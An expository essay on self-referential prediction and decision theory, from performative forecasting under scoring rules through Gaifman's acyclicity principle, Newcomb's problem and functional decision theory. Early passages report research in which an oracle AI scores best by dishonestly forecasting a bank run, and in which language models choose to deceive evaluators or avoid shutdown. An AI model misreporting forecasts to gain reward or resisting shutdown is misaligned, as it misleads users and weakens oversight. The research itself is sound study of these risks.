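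In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask what this implies for a forecaster who wants the best score. Under a *proper scoring rule* for probability forecasts, a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting honest beliefs. Researchers have considered using such rules to train an *oracle AI*, a system that only answers questions. If the oracle's answers influence events, an honest forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the oracle still believes the forecast after making it.

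Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it reports probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected score |
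|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain. This report is dishonest, because the forecaster knows that making it will raise the true probability of a run only to 0.946. It also does harm, since a forecast of 0.1 would have left the bank fairly safe.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is typical. For any strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest report scores best in the ordinary case, there are situations where the only honest forecast does not score best. If we draw f at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes of 0 and 1. The error can be large. With two outcomes, the quadratic rule and a linear f with slope α, the best-scoring report can be off by as much as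 α/2, and for slopes up to 0.5 some cases reach this limit. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random functions, the distance between the reported and actual distributions averaged 0.10.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences events, some proper rules make the error arbitrarily small. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. If there are several honest forecasts, these rules still favour the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is small, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

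A more promising remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. Suppose it treats the probability of each outcome as given while it adjusts its report, then updates that probability and repeats. This process can stop only at honest reports, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering events. This is retraining again, and the starting point determines where it ends. In the bank example, the forecasts go to 0.1 if they start below 0.6 and to 0.9 if they start above it, although f is steeper than 1 near 0.6. The bank may still fail, even though nobody chose the bank run to improve a score.

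### Text about AI as a self-fulfilling forecast

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of speculation about how AI systems will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences the behaviour it describes. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and one from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems chose either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

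The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two options. The bad option would be useful to an AI with aims of its own, such as deceiving its evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effects would generalise.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations held back |
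|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect that carries over to new situations. The evidence that gloomy forecasts are self-fulfilling is weaker. Documents about bad AI raised the rate by 6 points in the situations they covered but did not raise it in others. Removing all discussion of AI had a clearer effect, but the filter discarded over 9% of the main training text, so it may have changed more than what the model learned about AI.

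Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy does not explain. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they also report that other ways of adding such text have lasting bad effects.

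The experiment covers one pass through the causal loop, from text to behaviour. In the full loop, people would also write about the new model's behaviour, and that writing would help train the next model. Whether this process would stabilise depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before, and multiple-choice answers from one generation of small models are not enough to determine that.

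### Intentions and self-descriptions

Philosophers and computer scientists had used "causal" and "self-reference" together long before this work, in two other senses.

John Searle argued in 1983 that intentions are *causally self-referential*. Someone carries out an intention to raise her arm only if the intention itself causes the arm to go up. Searle discusses a case from Roderick Chisholm in which a man intends to kill his uncle and is so agitated by the plan that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man's intention caused the death, but not in the right way, so he did not carry it out.

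On Searle's account, an intention succeeds only if it is one of the causes of the action, because its content includes this requirement. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, is true if the run happens, whatever caused it. The intention's content is logically self-referential because it refers to the intention itself, but the requirement it contains is causal. This self-reference is usually harmless. However, an intention to raise one's arm without this very intention having any influence could never succeed, because it would have to both cause the movement and not cause it.

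The second sense concerns programs that can inspect and change a description of their own state. Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language for writing such programs in the early 1980s. Pattie Maes later called the link between a program and its description a *causal connection*, meaning that if either changes, the other changes to match. Her example was a program that controls a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

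A quine assembles an accurate description of itself, a copy of its own text, but altering that copy does not change how the quine runs. Smith's programs can use their descriptions to change how they run, for instance to recover from an error. An accurate self-description therefore does not by itself give an agent control over its own behaviour.

### Cases that mix both kinds

An electronic inverter outputs a high voltage if its input is low and a low voltage if its input is high. If we connect its output to its input, the circuit diagram implies x = not-x, which neither "high" nor "low" satisfies. A real inverter connected this way usually settles at a voltage in between, where its output equals its input. This is possible because its output varies continuously with its input. Three inverters in a ring imply the same equation, but they oscillate because the signal takes time to go round,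 and engineers use such rings to generate regular pulses. The contradiction arises only when we describe the circuit as having two possible values and no delay.

Logical self-reference also returns if defy() has to calculate its forecast instead of reading it. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person who works out what a predictor will predict and then does something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the predictor and the person may never both have enough time. The predictor has to simulate the person's calculation, which includes a simulation of the predictor, and so on. Each calculation can finish only after the other, as with two copies of MirrorBot. The agent can defy the forecast only if one side stops calculating first, and the other side then determines whether the forecast is correct.

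A forecast can also depend on the event it is about. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. In his main example, a child is about to put a sticker on one of two presents, knowing that one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle who perceives the future announces that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. The child's choice helps cause the outcome, the outcome causes the announcement, and the announcement may influence the choice.

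Such a circle has no next round in which the forecast could turn out false. If an infallible oracle told defy() which bill it would take, the action would have to both match the announcement and differ from it. So no consistent history contains both that announcement and an agent that follows defy()'s code. Gallow's oracle is only generally accurate, so it can be mistaken. To evaluate a choice, Gallow breaks the circle by supposing that the choice does not depend on the announcement, and then asks what would follow. On this analysis, putting the sticker on one's own present does not cause the toy to be inside it.

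Time travel gives a physical version of the same structure. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* describes a pool ball that drops into a pocket, goes through a wormhole into the past, and knocks its earlier self into that pocket. Physicists have proved that this history is mathematically self-consistent. If the older ball always knocked the younger one away from the pocket, it would never have made the journey. Every step is causal, but the history as a whole has to satisfy x = f(x) because the chain of causes ends where it began. The form x(t+1) = f(x(t)) guarantees an outcome only if later events do not influence earlier ones.

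Self-reference has different consequences for a fixed theory than for beliefs that people or machines keep revising. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, start from a language that, like a programming language, can describe every process it has to deal with, including its own interpreter. For a fixed theory, constructing self-referential sentences in such a language leads to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the theory may change with events, a similar construction gives a belief for every state of a process. The belief predicts what the process does in that state, and when the state changes, the belief's own update rule turns it into the belief for the new state, so no observation of that process can refute the belief.

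Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such beliefs complete, and expect automated learners to drift towards them. Their proof shows that these beliefs exist, but not that learners will find them. It covers both a scientist who revises a theory to fit the facts and a bot whose announcements change the facts to fit the theory. In both cases, belief and world end up agreeing, so an observer could tell the cases apart only from a record of whether the belief or the world changed.

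Causal and logical self-reference are hardest to separate when a predictor runs a copy of the agent. The agent's choice does not cause the forecast, because the predictor has already made it. But the same program produces both, so they cannot differ, whereas a newspaper's forecast about a bank can turn out to be wrong.

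## Whether a choice may figure among its own reasons

An agent that knows somebody has forecast its choice may treat that choice as evidence about the forecast, and so as a reason for choosing. Gaifman argues that this reasoning is incoherent. He starts from an analogy between truth and rationality, in which some choices behave like the liar sentence and others like the truth-teller. He then proposes a restriction on reasons that resembles Russell's theory of types. In a rival approach, the agent can predict its own choice, and the goal is to find one that still seems best after the prediction.

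### The Irrational Man and the Rational Man

Mr Z offers Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam can take only the left box or both boxes. Mr Z then promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Adam is sure that Mr Z is trustworthy and a perfect reasoner. A choice is rational if Adam believes that no other option would bring him more, and irrational if he believes that some other option would.

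1. Without the bonus, the rational choice is to take both boxes, so taking one looks irrational and should earn the bonus.
2. If Adam takes one box because he expects $110, he is doing what he believes is best. His choice is therefore rational, and he gets no bonus.
3. If he now takes both boxes as the "irrational" choice, because he expects $120, that choice is rational for the same reason.

It does not help Adam to conclude that he cannot earn the bonus, ignore it and take both boxes. If taking both is the only rational choice, taking one would be irrational and would earn the bonus after all. This is the counterpart of the strengthened liar paradox. Tossing a coin does not help either, because if tossing were rational it would earn no bonus, and the $15 it brings on average is less than the $20 in the two boxes.

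Gaifman answers that the bonus condition cannot be one of Adam's reasons. Adam should take both boxes because $20 is more than $10, and ignore the thought that taking one would now be irrational.

Unlike the liar sentence, which on Gaifman's view has no truth value, Mr Z's condition is true or false, and anybody can check which once Adam has chosen. If Adam takes one box on a whim, believing that it is the worse option, he gets $110. Only Adam is unable to use the condition, and only while he is deliberating. Gaifman compares this with Moore's paradox, in which anyone except Moore can sensibly assert, "There is a finch in the garden and Moore does not believe it."

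Some people told Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, because Adam maximises his winnings if and only if he does not maximise them. Gaifman replies that this would follow only if Adam could get the $100 by choosing rationally. Adam cannot, so the most he can get by choosing rationally is $20, and the game is consistent.

In the companion puzzle, the Rational Man, Mr Z pays the bonus for a rational choice. Adam takes both boxes and gets $120, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to do so. Suppose that opening the second box costs $11. Without the bonus, taking both brings $9 and taking one brings $10, so Adam should take one. If he could count the bonus as a reason, assuming that either choice was rational would make it the better one. If taking both is rational, it brings $109 against $10 for taking one. If taking one is rational, it brings $110 against $9 for taking both. The program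 choose() likewise had two consistent outputs.

### Cassandra's second prediction

In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra foresight and then condemned her to be disbelieved. In Gaifman's modern version, Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve against the loan.

| Outcome of lending | Utility for Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
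|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays only the loan | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The money is lost | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Refusing has a utility of 0. Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 on Eve's own estimates and −3.3 on Cassandra's. Eve combines the two, weighting each based on past success. Cassandra's record gives her a weight of 0.8, so lending is worth 0.2 × 8.9 − 0.8 × 3.3 = −0.86, and Eve should refuse.

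But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, that prediction is false and Cassandra's weight drops to, say, 0.7. Lending is then worth 0.3 × 8.9 − 0.7 × 3.3 = 0.36, so Eve should have lent. If she lends, the prediction is true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and lending is worth even less than before. Eve would be indifferent at a weight of about 0.73, but whichever choice she makes puts the weight on the side where the other choice is better.

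The puzzle does not depend on expected utility. Suppose that Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, advises Eve not to lend but predicts that she will. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and Eve's rule no longer tells her to follow Cassandra's advice. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, and her rule tells her that she should have refused.

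Gaifman resolves this by arguing that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice as a guide and also use her own response to it as evidence of how good the advice is. Eve's choice does not affect how much Cassandra knows about Clive, only the record that Eve will see afterwards. So Eve should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse.

Oddly, this means Eve may change her answer if Clive repeats his request an hour later. Gaifman lets agents reason about their past choices, so she may count the failed prediction, lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7 and lend. The circle then becomes a sequence in time, as with the repeated election forecasts, and each of Eve's answers uses the evidence available when she gave it.

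Cassandra also has an opposite, the prophet Jonah, who gives advice and adds that he knows people will take it. Following the advice then confirms his reliability, which seems to give people a further reason to follow it. Gaifman excludes this reason too, as he does the bonus for rationality, although it leads to no contradiction.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman writes a choice in the form

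I make A true, for reasons R

where A is something that the agent can bring about. His *acyclicity principle* allows R to mention A and the other options, but not the agent's choosing of one of them. If the agent could reword R to avoid mentioning the choosing, R is acceptable. R may also mention other people's choices and the agent's own past or future ones.

Gaifman argues for the principle directly and treats the paradoxes as supporting evidence. If Mr Z offers $100 for making A true, the agent has a reason to make A true. If he offers $100 for *choosing* to make A true, the agent can still only make A true, perhaps with visible effort so that Mr Z believes it was deliberate. Gaifman thinks that even if Mr Z had a device that could read intentions, nobody could try to have an intention just in order to have it, because people cannot bring about their own reasons for making A true.

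The principle has one exception, which Gaifman calls *signalling*. A man goes to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. His choice is part of his reason for going, but only because she will know about it. If Mr Z did not realise that Adam had heard about the bonus, Adam could use this exception by taking one box to make Mr Z think him irrational. This would not fool an omniscient Mr Z.

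The exception may also cover programs that read each other's code. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice figures among its own reasons only as something the other program has proved. This is closer to the trip to the airport than to Adam's reasoning.

For agents that use probabilities, Gaifman defines *given-world events* as those on which, in the agent's judgement, its choice has no bearing. The principle then requires choices to be independent of such events:

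P(E | A) = P(E)

for every option A and every given-world event E. Cassandra's expertise is one such event, so Eve's choice must not count as evidence about it. This is a substantial restriction on Eve's beliefs. She normally expects a forecaster with more past successes to be more reliable, and now has to exempt one prediction from that rule.

### From acyclicity to a ban on self-prediction

Isaac Levi holds that an agent cannot know, while deliberating, what it will choose, and cannot rule out any option it still regards as open. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, goes further and excludes all probabilities for the agent's own acts from decision models. Both bans follow from Gaifman's principle. An agent's estimate of how likely it is to choose A is a statement about its choosing A, so the estimate cannot be among its reasons for choosing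 A. Knowing that it will choose A amounts to an estimate of 1, and ruling A out amounts to an estimate of 0.

Such an estimate may be hidden in an agent's other beliefs. Spohn points out that if the probability of some event E depends on whether the agent does A, the agent's beliefs about E determine a probability for A:

P(A) = (P(E) − P(E | not A)) / (P(E | A) − P(E | not A))

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, and an agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.3. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), so the agent has implicitly assigned a probability of about 0.296 to taking one box. If E is independent of A, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the formula gives no probability for A. Gaifman's independence requirement therefore rules out these implicit estimates too.

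Spohn also argues for his ban directly. An agent chooses the act whose results it likes best, however probable the act was beforehand, so its choices and preferences could not reveal that probability. Bets could not reveal it either. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee but would drink coffee for $3. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $5 if she drinks coffee and costs her $1,000 if she does not. She accepts and drinks the coffee, even if she would otherwise almost certainly have drunk tea. The $1,000 stake makes no difference, because she controls the result. Spohn therefore rejects Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to any other event.

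Gaifman considers some apparent self-predictions harmless. Suppose someone has decided to take whichever option a long calculation favours, and a friend who is quicker at arithmetic announces the answer. The choice was already made, and the friend only helps to carry it out. By the same standard, a program may use a faster trace of its own code as a shortcut, provided the code would reach the same output without it.

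People who toss a coin to make a decision have chosen to toss it, and their probabilities are about how it will land. Gaifman treats someone who says "I'll probably take the job" similarly. In his view, she has left the decision to a part of herself that follows inclination, and she is predicting what that part will do. This seems strained as a description of ordinary people, and he concedes that the line between deliberation and intuition is often hopelessly blurred.

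### "We reason alike"

Hofstadter assumes that two rational players in the same position in the Prisoner's Dilemma will make the same choice. The outcome must then be mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10 instead of 1, so he concludes that a rational player cooperates.

Gaifman objects that the player infers the other's action from her own act of choosing, which the acyclicity principle forbids. Continuing the argument also undermines it, because if the other player cooperates for the reason just given, she would get 11 by defecting and so should defect. Describing the other player as "my identical twin" instead of "rational" changes nothing, because she still has to infer how her twin reasons from how she does.

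An acceptable version would start from facts that make the two *actions* likely to match, whatever the players' reasons. Gaifman denies that similarity alone is such a fact. Two identical coins in separate rooms will land heads about equally often, but the result of one toss is no evidence about the other. David Lewis had argued that a modest similarity is enough if mutual cooperation pays 1,000 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1,001, because the evidential calculation then favours cooperation once the players match with a probability above 0.5005. Gaifman replies that this probability corresponds to a correlation of 0.001. Even so small a correlation would need an explanation, such as an influence between the players or a common cause.

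The comparison with coins is fair for people who merely have similar characters, but not for two copies of a deterministic program with the same input, because their actions cannot differ. The program can establish this from the code without predicting its own choice. The acceptable version of the argument therefore applies, and the program can cooperate without violating Gaifman's principle.

### Newcomb's problem: causality against agency

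Gaifman removes the predictor from Newcomb's problem because predicting the player's choice introduces an obvious but unnecessary circularity. In his version, Eve has played many times and watched others play. The opaque box has nearly always been full when the player took only that box, and empty when the player took both.

If Eve judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, the principle requires her to assign "full" the same probability whichever option she considers. She then has to disregard all the trials she has seen, and should take both boxes. If she judges that her choice does have a bearing, the contents are not a given-world event, even though they are already in place. She may then use the correlation, and should take one box.

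The principle therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem. It only prevents Eve from using the correlation while maintaining that her choice has no bearing on the contents. Gaifman sees a conflict here between two ideas that normally agree, our idea of causality and our idea of an agent. Under the first, Eve cannot affect a box that somebody has already filled. If her friends could see into it, they would want her to take both boxes whatever they saw. Under the second, an agent is someone whose choices make a difference to the outcome, and in this game people who take one box get rich.

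Gaifman sides with agency. Lewis had explained why two-boxers are not rich by saying that the game rewards irrationality. Gaifman accepts that the world can favour stupid people, who cannot help being stupid, but replies that anyone can take one box. He compares Lewis to a gambler who sees a coin land tails 90 times out of 100, still bets on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical, and complains of discrimination when he loses.

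This does not explain how a choice can bear on a past event. One answer, from functional decision theory, is that the agent chooses the output of a computation that the predictor also ran. Spohn, who had long defended taking both boxes, gives another in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), where he argues that even a causal decision theorist should take only one.

Spohn distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it, using Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist will pay a person $10,000 if a brain scanner shows by midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would make her sick for a few hours. By noon the scan is over, so she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, it seems that she cannot form the intention. Spohn replies that she can decide before midnight to drink and not to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading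 and the drinking, and it is worth $10,000 minus the sickness. Similarly, a decision to take one box could cause both the prediction and the act, without any influence on the past.

For this to work in Newcomb's problem, the agent must have been committed to taking one box before the prediction, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. His solution to the toxin puzzle also conflicts with Gaifman's. Kavka's scanner is the kind of device that Gaifman imagined for Mr Z, and Gaifman denied that anyone could set out to produce the required intention.

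### The crocodile

An ancient puzzle has been proposed as a counterexample to Gaifman's principle. A crocodile seizes a child and promises to return it if and only if the parents correctly predict what the crocodile will do. If they predict that it will return the child, it can keep its promise by either returning the child or eating it. If they predict that it will eat the child, it cannot keep its promise. Eating the child would make the prediction correct, so the crocodile should have returned it, and returning the child would make the prediction wrong, so the crocodile should not have returned it.

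Spalding (2025) recounts in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* that the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis analysed this in 2016 as a game between the parents and the crocodile. The game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. In it, the parents predict the worst and the crocodile eats the child. The parents would not regret that prediction whatever the crocodile did, but that prediction starts the loop. Gerogiorgakis concludes that the parents can obey the rules of Spohn and Gaifman and still have no stable rational choice.

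The example suggests that the acyclicity principle cannot remove every circle from a decision problem, but whether the parents' reasoning is at fault is less clear. The contradiction lies in the crocodile's promise, which nobody could keep after the second prediction, just as no forecaster could always announce a correct forecast to defy(). If the crocodile can break its promise, it does one thing or the other, and the parents face an ordinary choice under uncertainty.

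### May a deliberating agent predict itself?

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, agrees with Spohn that the theory does not need probabilities for the agent's own acts, but holds that an agent may have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers the argument about bets by comparing a bet on one's own act to a thermometer that warms the liquid it measures. The bet is a poor way to measure the probability, but the probability may still exist. Joyce also thinks that an agent who regards herself as free need not base beliefs about her acts on her past behaviour. Her decision to drink tea, for example, is new evidence that she will drink it.

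Hájek (2016) examines the consequences of the ban in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and concludes that it is mistaken. If deliberation removed the probabilities of the agent's options, people's beliefs would have gaps whenever they thought about what to do. The usual definition of P(E | A) would give no result when A is one of those options, because P(A) would be missing. The standard rule for updating beliefs and the standard definition of independence would run into similar problems.

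Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 2002 that there was no compelling case for barring agents from assigning probabilities to their own options while deliberating, and that such a ban, even if correct, would matter less for theories of choice and games than some of its supporters claimed. Levi rejects both criticisms in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

The two sides do not always discuss the same ban. Vavova, replying to Hájek, takes the view to be that a deliberating agent should not *take into account* predictions of its choice, whereas Hájek takes it to be that the agent cannot rationally *have* probabilities for its choice. Gaifman forbids only their use, and calls them harmless as long as their values do not affect the deliberation. In an expected-utility calculation they usually do not, because the calculation uses P(E | A), which an agent can leave unchanged while raising or lowering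 P(A), provided that P(A) stays above zero. Hájek's argument about gaps therefore counts against Spohn but not against Gaifman.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be about terminology. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* shows that the ban holds in a model, based on Frank Ramsey's work, that defines probabilities by what an agent does. It also shows that the ban fails in a trivial extension of that model. The paper traces Joyce's rejection of the ban to how he defines words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". Whether an agent may *use* its prediction is a more substantial question, since the answer can change what the agent does.

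### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should test each option by imagining that it has finally decided on it. The agent works out the probabilities it would then have, and uses them to compare all the options. A decision is *ratifiable* if the option it selects still comes out best.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, an agent that has decided to take one box expects the opaque box to be full with probability 0.99. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take both expects $11,000 from both and $10,000 from one, so that decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey introduced the ratifiability test to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory, but later conceded that it does not always do so.

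Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a problem in which no option passes. A man in Damascus knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he knows he will escape if Death comes to the other city. Death has already predicted where he will be, and such predictions are right, say, 90% of the time.

| The man has decided to | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Chance of surviving in Damascus | Chance of surviving in Aleppo |
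|---|---|---|---|
| stay in Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each decision gives the man evidence that he should have made the other one. This is the same structure as contrary(), whose output had to differ from itself. If he wanted to meet Death, both decisions would be ratifiable, just as both outputs were consistent for choose().

The man can find a ratifiable option if he has a coin that Death cannot predict. Once he has decided to toss it, he expects Death to be in each city with probability 0.5. Staying, going and tossing all give him an even chance of avoiding Death, so no option beats tossing. In games where each player is good at predicting the other, the same reasoning leads the players to a Nash equilibrium.

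### Deliberation to equilibrium

Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells turned this test into a process in which the agent keeps updating its prediction of itself. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a feedback loop:

1. The agent assigns a probability to each of its options.
2. Because its choices are correlated with the state of the world, these probabilities are evidence about that state.
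3. The revised beliefs about the world change the expected utilities of the options.
4. The agent expects to choose what looks best, so it adjusts the probabilities of its options and begins again.

Let p be the probability the man assigns to staying in Damascus. He then expects Death to be there with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so his chance of survival is 0.9 − 0.8p if he stays and 0.1 + 0.8p if he goes. Suppose he changes p in each round by half the difference between these two chances.

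| Round | p | Chance of survival if he stays | Chance of survival if he goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 0.487 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

His prediction settles at 0.5, where neither city looks better. If in each round he became certain that he would choose the city that looked better, p would jump between 0 and 1 forever, as some of the repeated election forecasts did.

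The man's expectation that he will stay is thus a reason for him to leave, and Gaifman forbids such reasons. This one causes no contradiction, because each round revises an earlier state of mind. Gaifman's principle would also stop the oscillation, but in a different way. If the man judges that his choice has no bearing on where Death is, he needs one fixed probability that Death is in Damascus, and he goes wherever Death is less likely to be. If he judges that it does, as Eve may in Newcomb's problem, he has a 10% chance of survival in either city and can pick either. But in the first case he cannot use his estimate that he will probably stay to work out where Death expects him, which seems to discard relevant information.

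Jeffrey and Eells hoped that deliberation would also reconcile evidential and causal decision theory. At the end of deliberation, an agent knows the beliefs and desires from which it will act, so its act should provide no further evidence about a prediction. An evidential agent would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Skyrms found that deliberation does not reliably produce this result. Huttegger constructs models of deliberation that do so more often, and argues that the theories still conflict only when the agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly. They may also conflict if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides.

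Even if the man in Damascus settles on a probability of 0.5 that he will go to each city, he still has to be in one of them at midnight. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that deliberation may end with probabilities instead of a single option, and that the man may regret whichever city he ends up in. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the man's act, but Joyce does not. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

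Gallow and David Barnett propose a way to choose even when no option is ratifiable. They score each option by how far it falls short, assuming that the agent takes it and subtracting the alternative's expected utility from its own. In the original problem the two cities tie at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Now suppose that the journey to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.2. Staying scores 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and going scores −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0, so he should stay. The feedback loop would instead settle at p = 0.625, where the two options are again equally good. The scores therefore give a definite answer where the loop gives only a probability. But Jack Spencer argues that the scores sometimes rule out an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other, given the information that taking it provides.

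## Functional decision theory and the choice of a whole policy

The man in Damascus compares acts, and whichever city he expects to choose looks like the wrong one. *Functional decision theory* instead has the agent choose the output of its decision rule, assuming that a good predictor has worked out the same output. Death's forecast then varies with the man's choice. He has a 10% chance of survival in either city, so even a small travel cost is a reason to stay in Damascus.

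*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the theory as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends it in a philosophy journal. Few philosophers have accepted it. According to a hostile essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), one could count on one hand the academic decision theorists who do.

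### A formula that contains its own name

Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x the agent's observations, V its utility and E an expected value. With quotation marks where Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining, the rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one node of the graph to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, then recalculates everything the node's arrows lead to and leaves the rest unchanged.

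The rule's name appears on both sides, as it did in choose(), the program that called itself and never finished, but here the quotation marks prevent the regress. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action that the calculation returns, while "FDT(P, G, x)" on the right is only the label of a node in G. To evaluate an action, the agent writes it into that node and follows the arrows. It does not need to know the node's real value, so the calculation does not have to run itself. G contains a label that mentions G, but the agent can construct such a self-description in the same way as a quine.

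Causal decision theory applies "do" to the physical act and maximises E(V | do(act = a), x). Evidential decision theory uses no causal graph and maximises E(V | a, x).

### The graph for Newcomb's problem

In the functional agent's graph, one node represents the function's output. Arrows run from this node to the act and the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from both the contents and the act to the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction. A separate node makes the predictor accurate with probability 0.99.

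If the agent sets the output to "one box", it takes one box, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If it sets the output to "two boxes", that probability falls to 0.01. The evidential agent used the same probabilities, so the expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the functional agent takes one box.

| Theory | What the agent supposes | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
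| Evidential | it learns that it performs the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | the act changes and the prediction does not | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Functional | the function's output changes | $990,000 | $11,000 |

As before, p is the causal agent's probability that the box is full.

The functional agent keeps to its choice even after it knows that it will take one box and that the million is therefore almost certainly there. To evaluate taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, it must again set the function's output to "two boxes", which changes the prediction as well.

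The functional and evidential agents get the same figures here for different reasons, but they choose differently in a problem called *XOR blackmail*. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether it has them sends the owner a letter in exactly two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000 in response, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The evidential agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house has no termites. The functional agent refuses because its graph has no arrow from the function to the termites. If one house in 100 has termites, owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and owners who would refuse lose $10,000.

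### Supposing that a function has another output

An agent whose function returns "one box" must still consider what would follow if the function returned "two boxes". The function cannot return "two boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7000, so the agent is evaluating a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

In *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek states the causal formula using *imaging*, which moves the probability of each possible world where the agent does not perform an act to the most similar worlds where it does. A false statement of arithmetic holds in no possible world, so when imaging on such a statement, there are no worlds to move the probability to.

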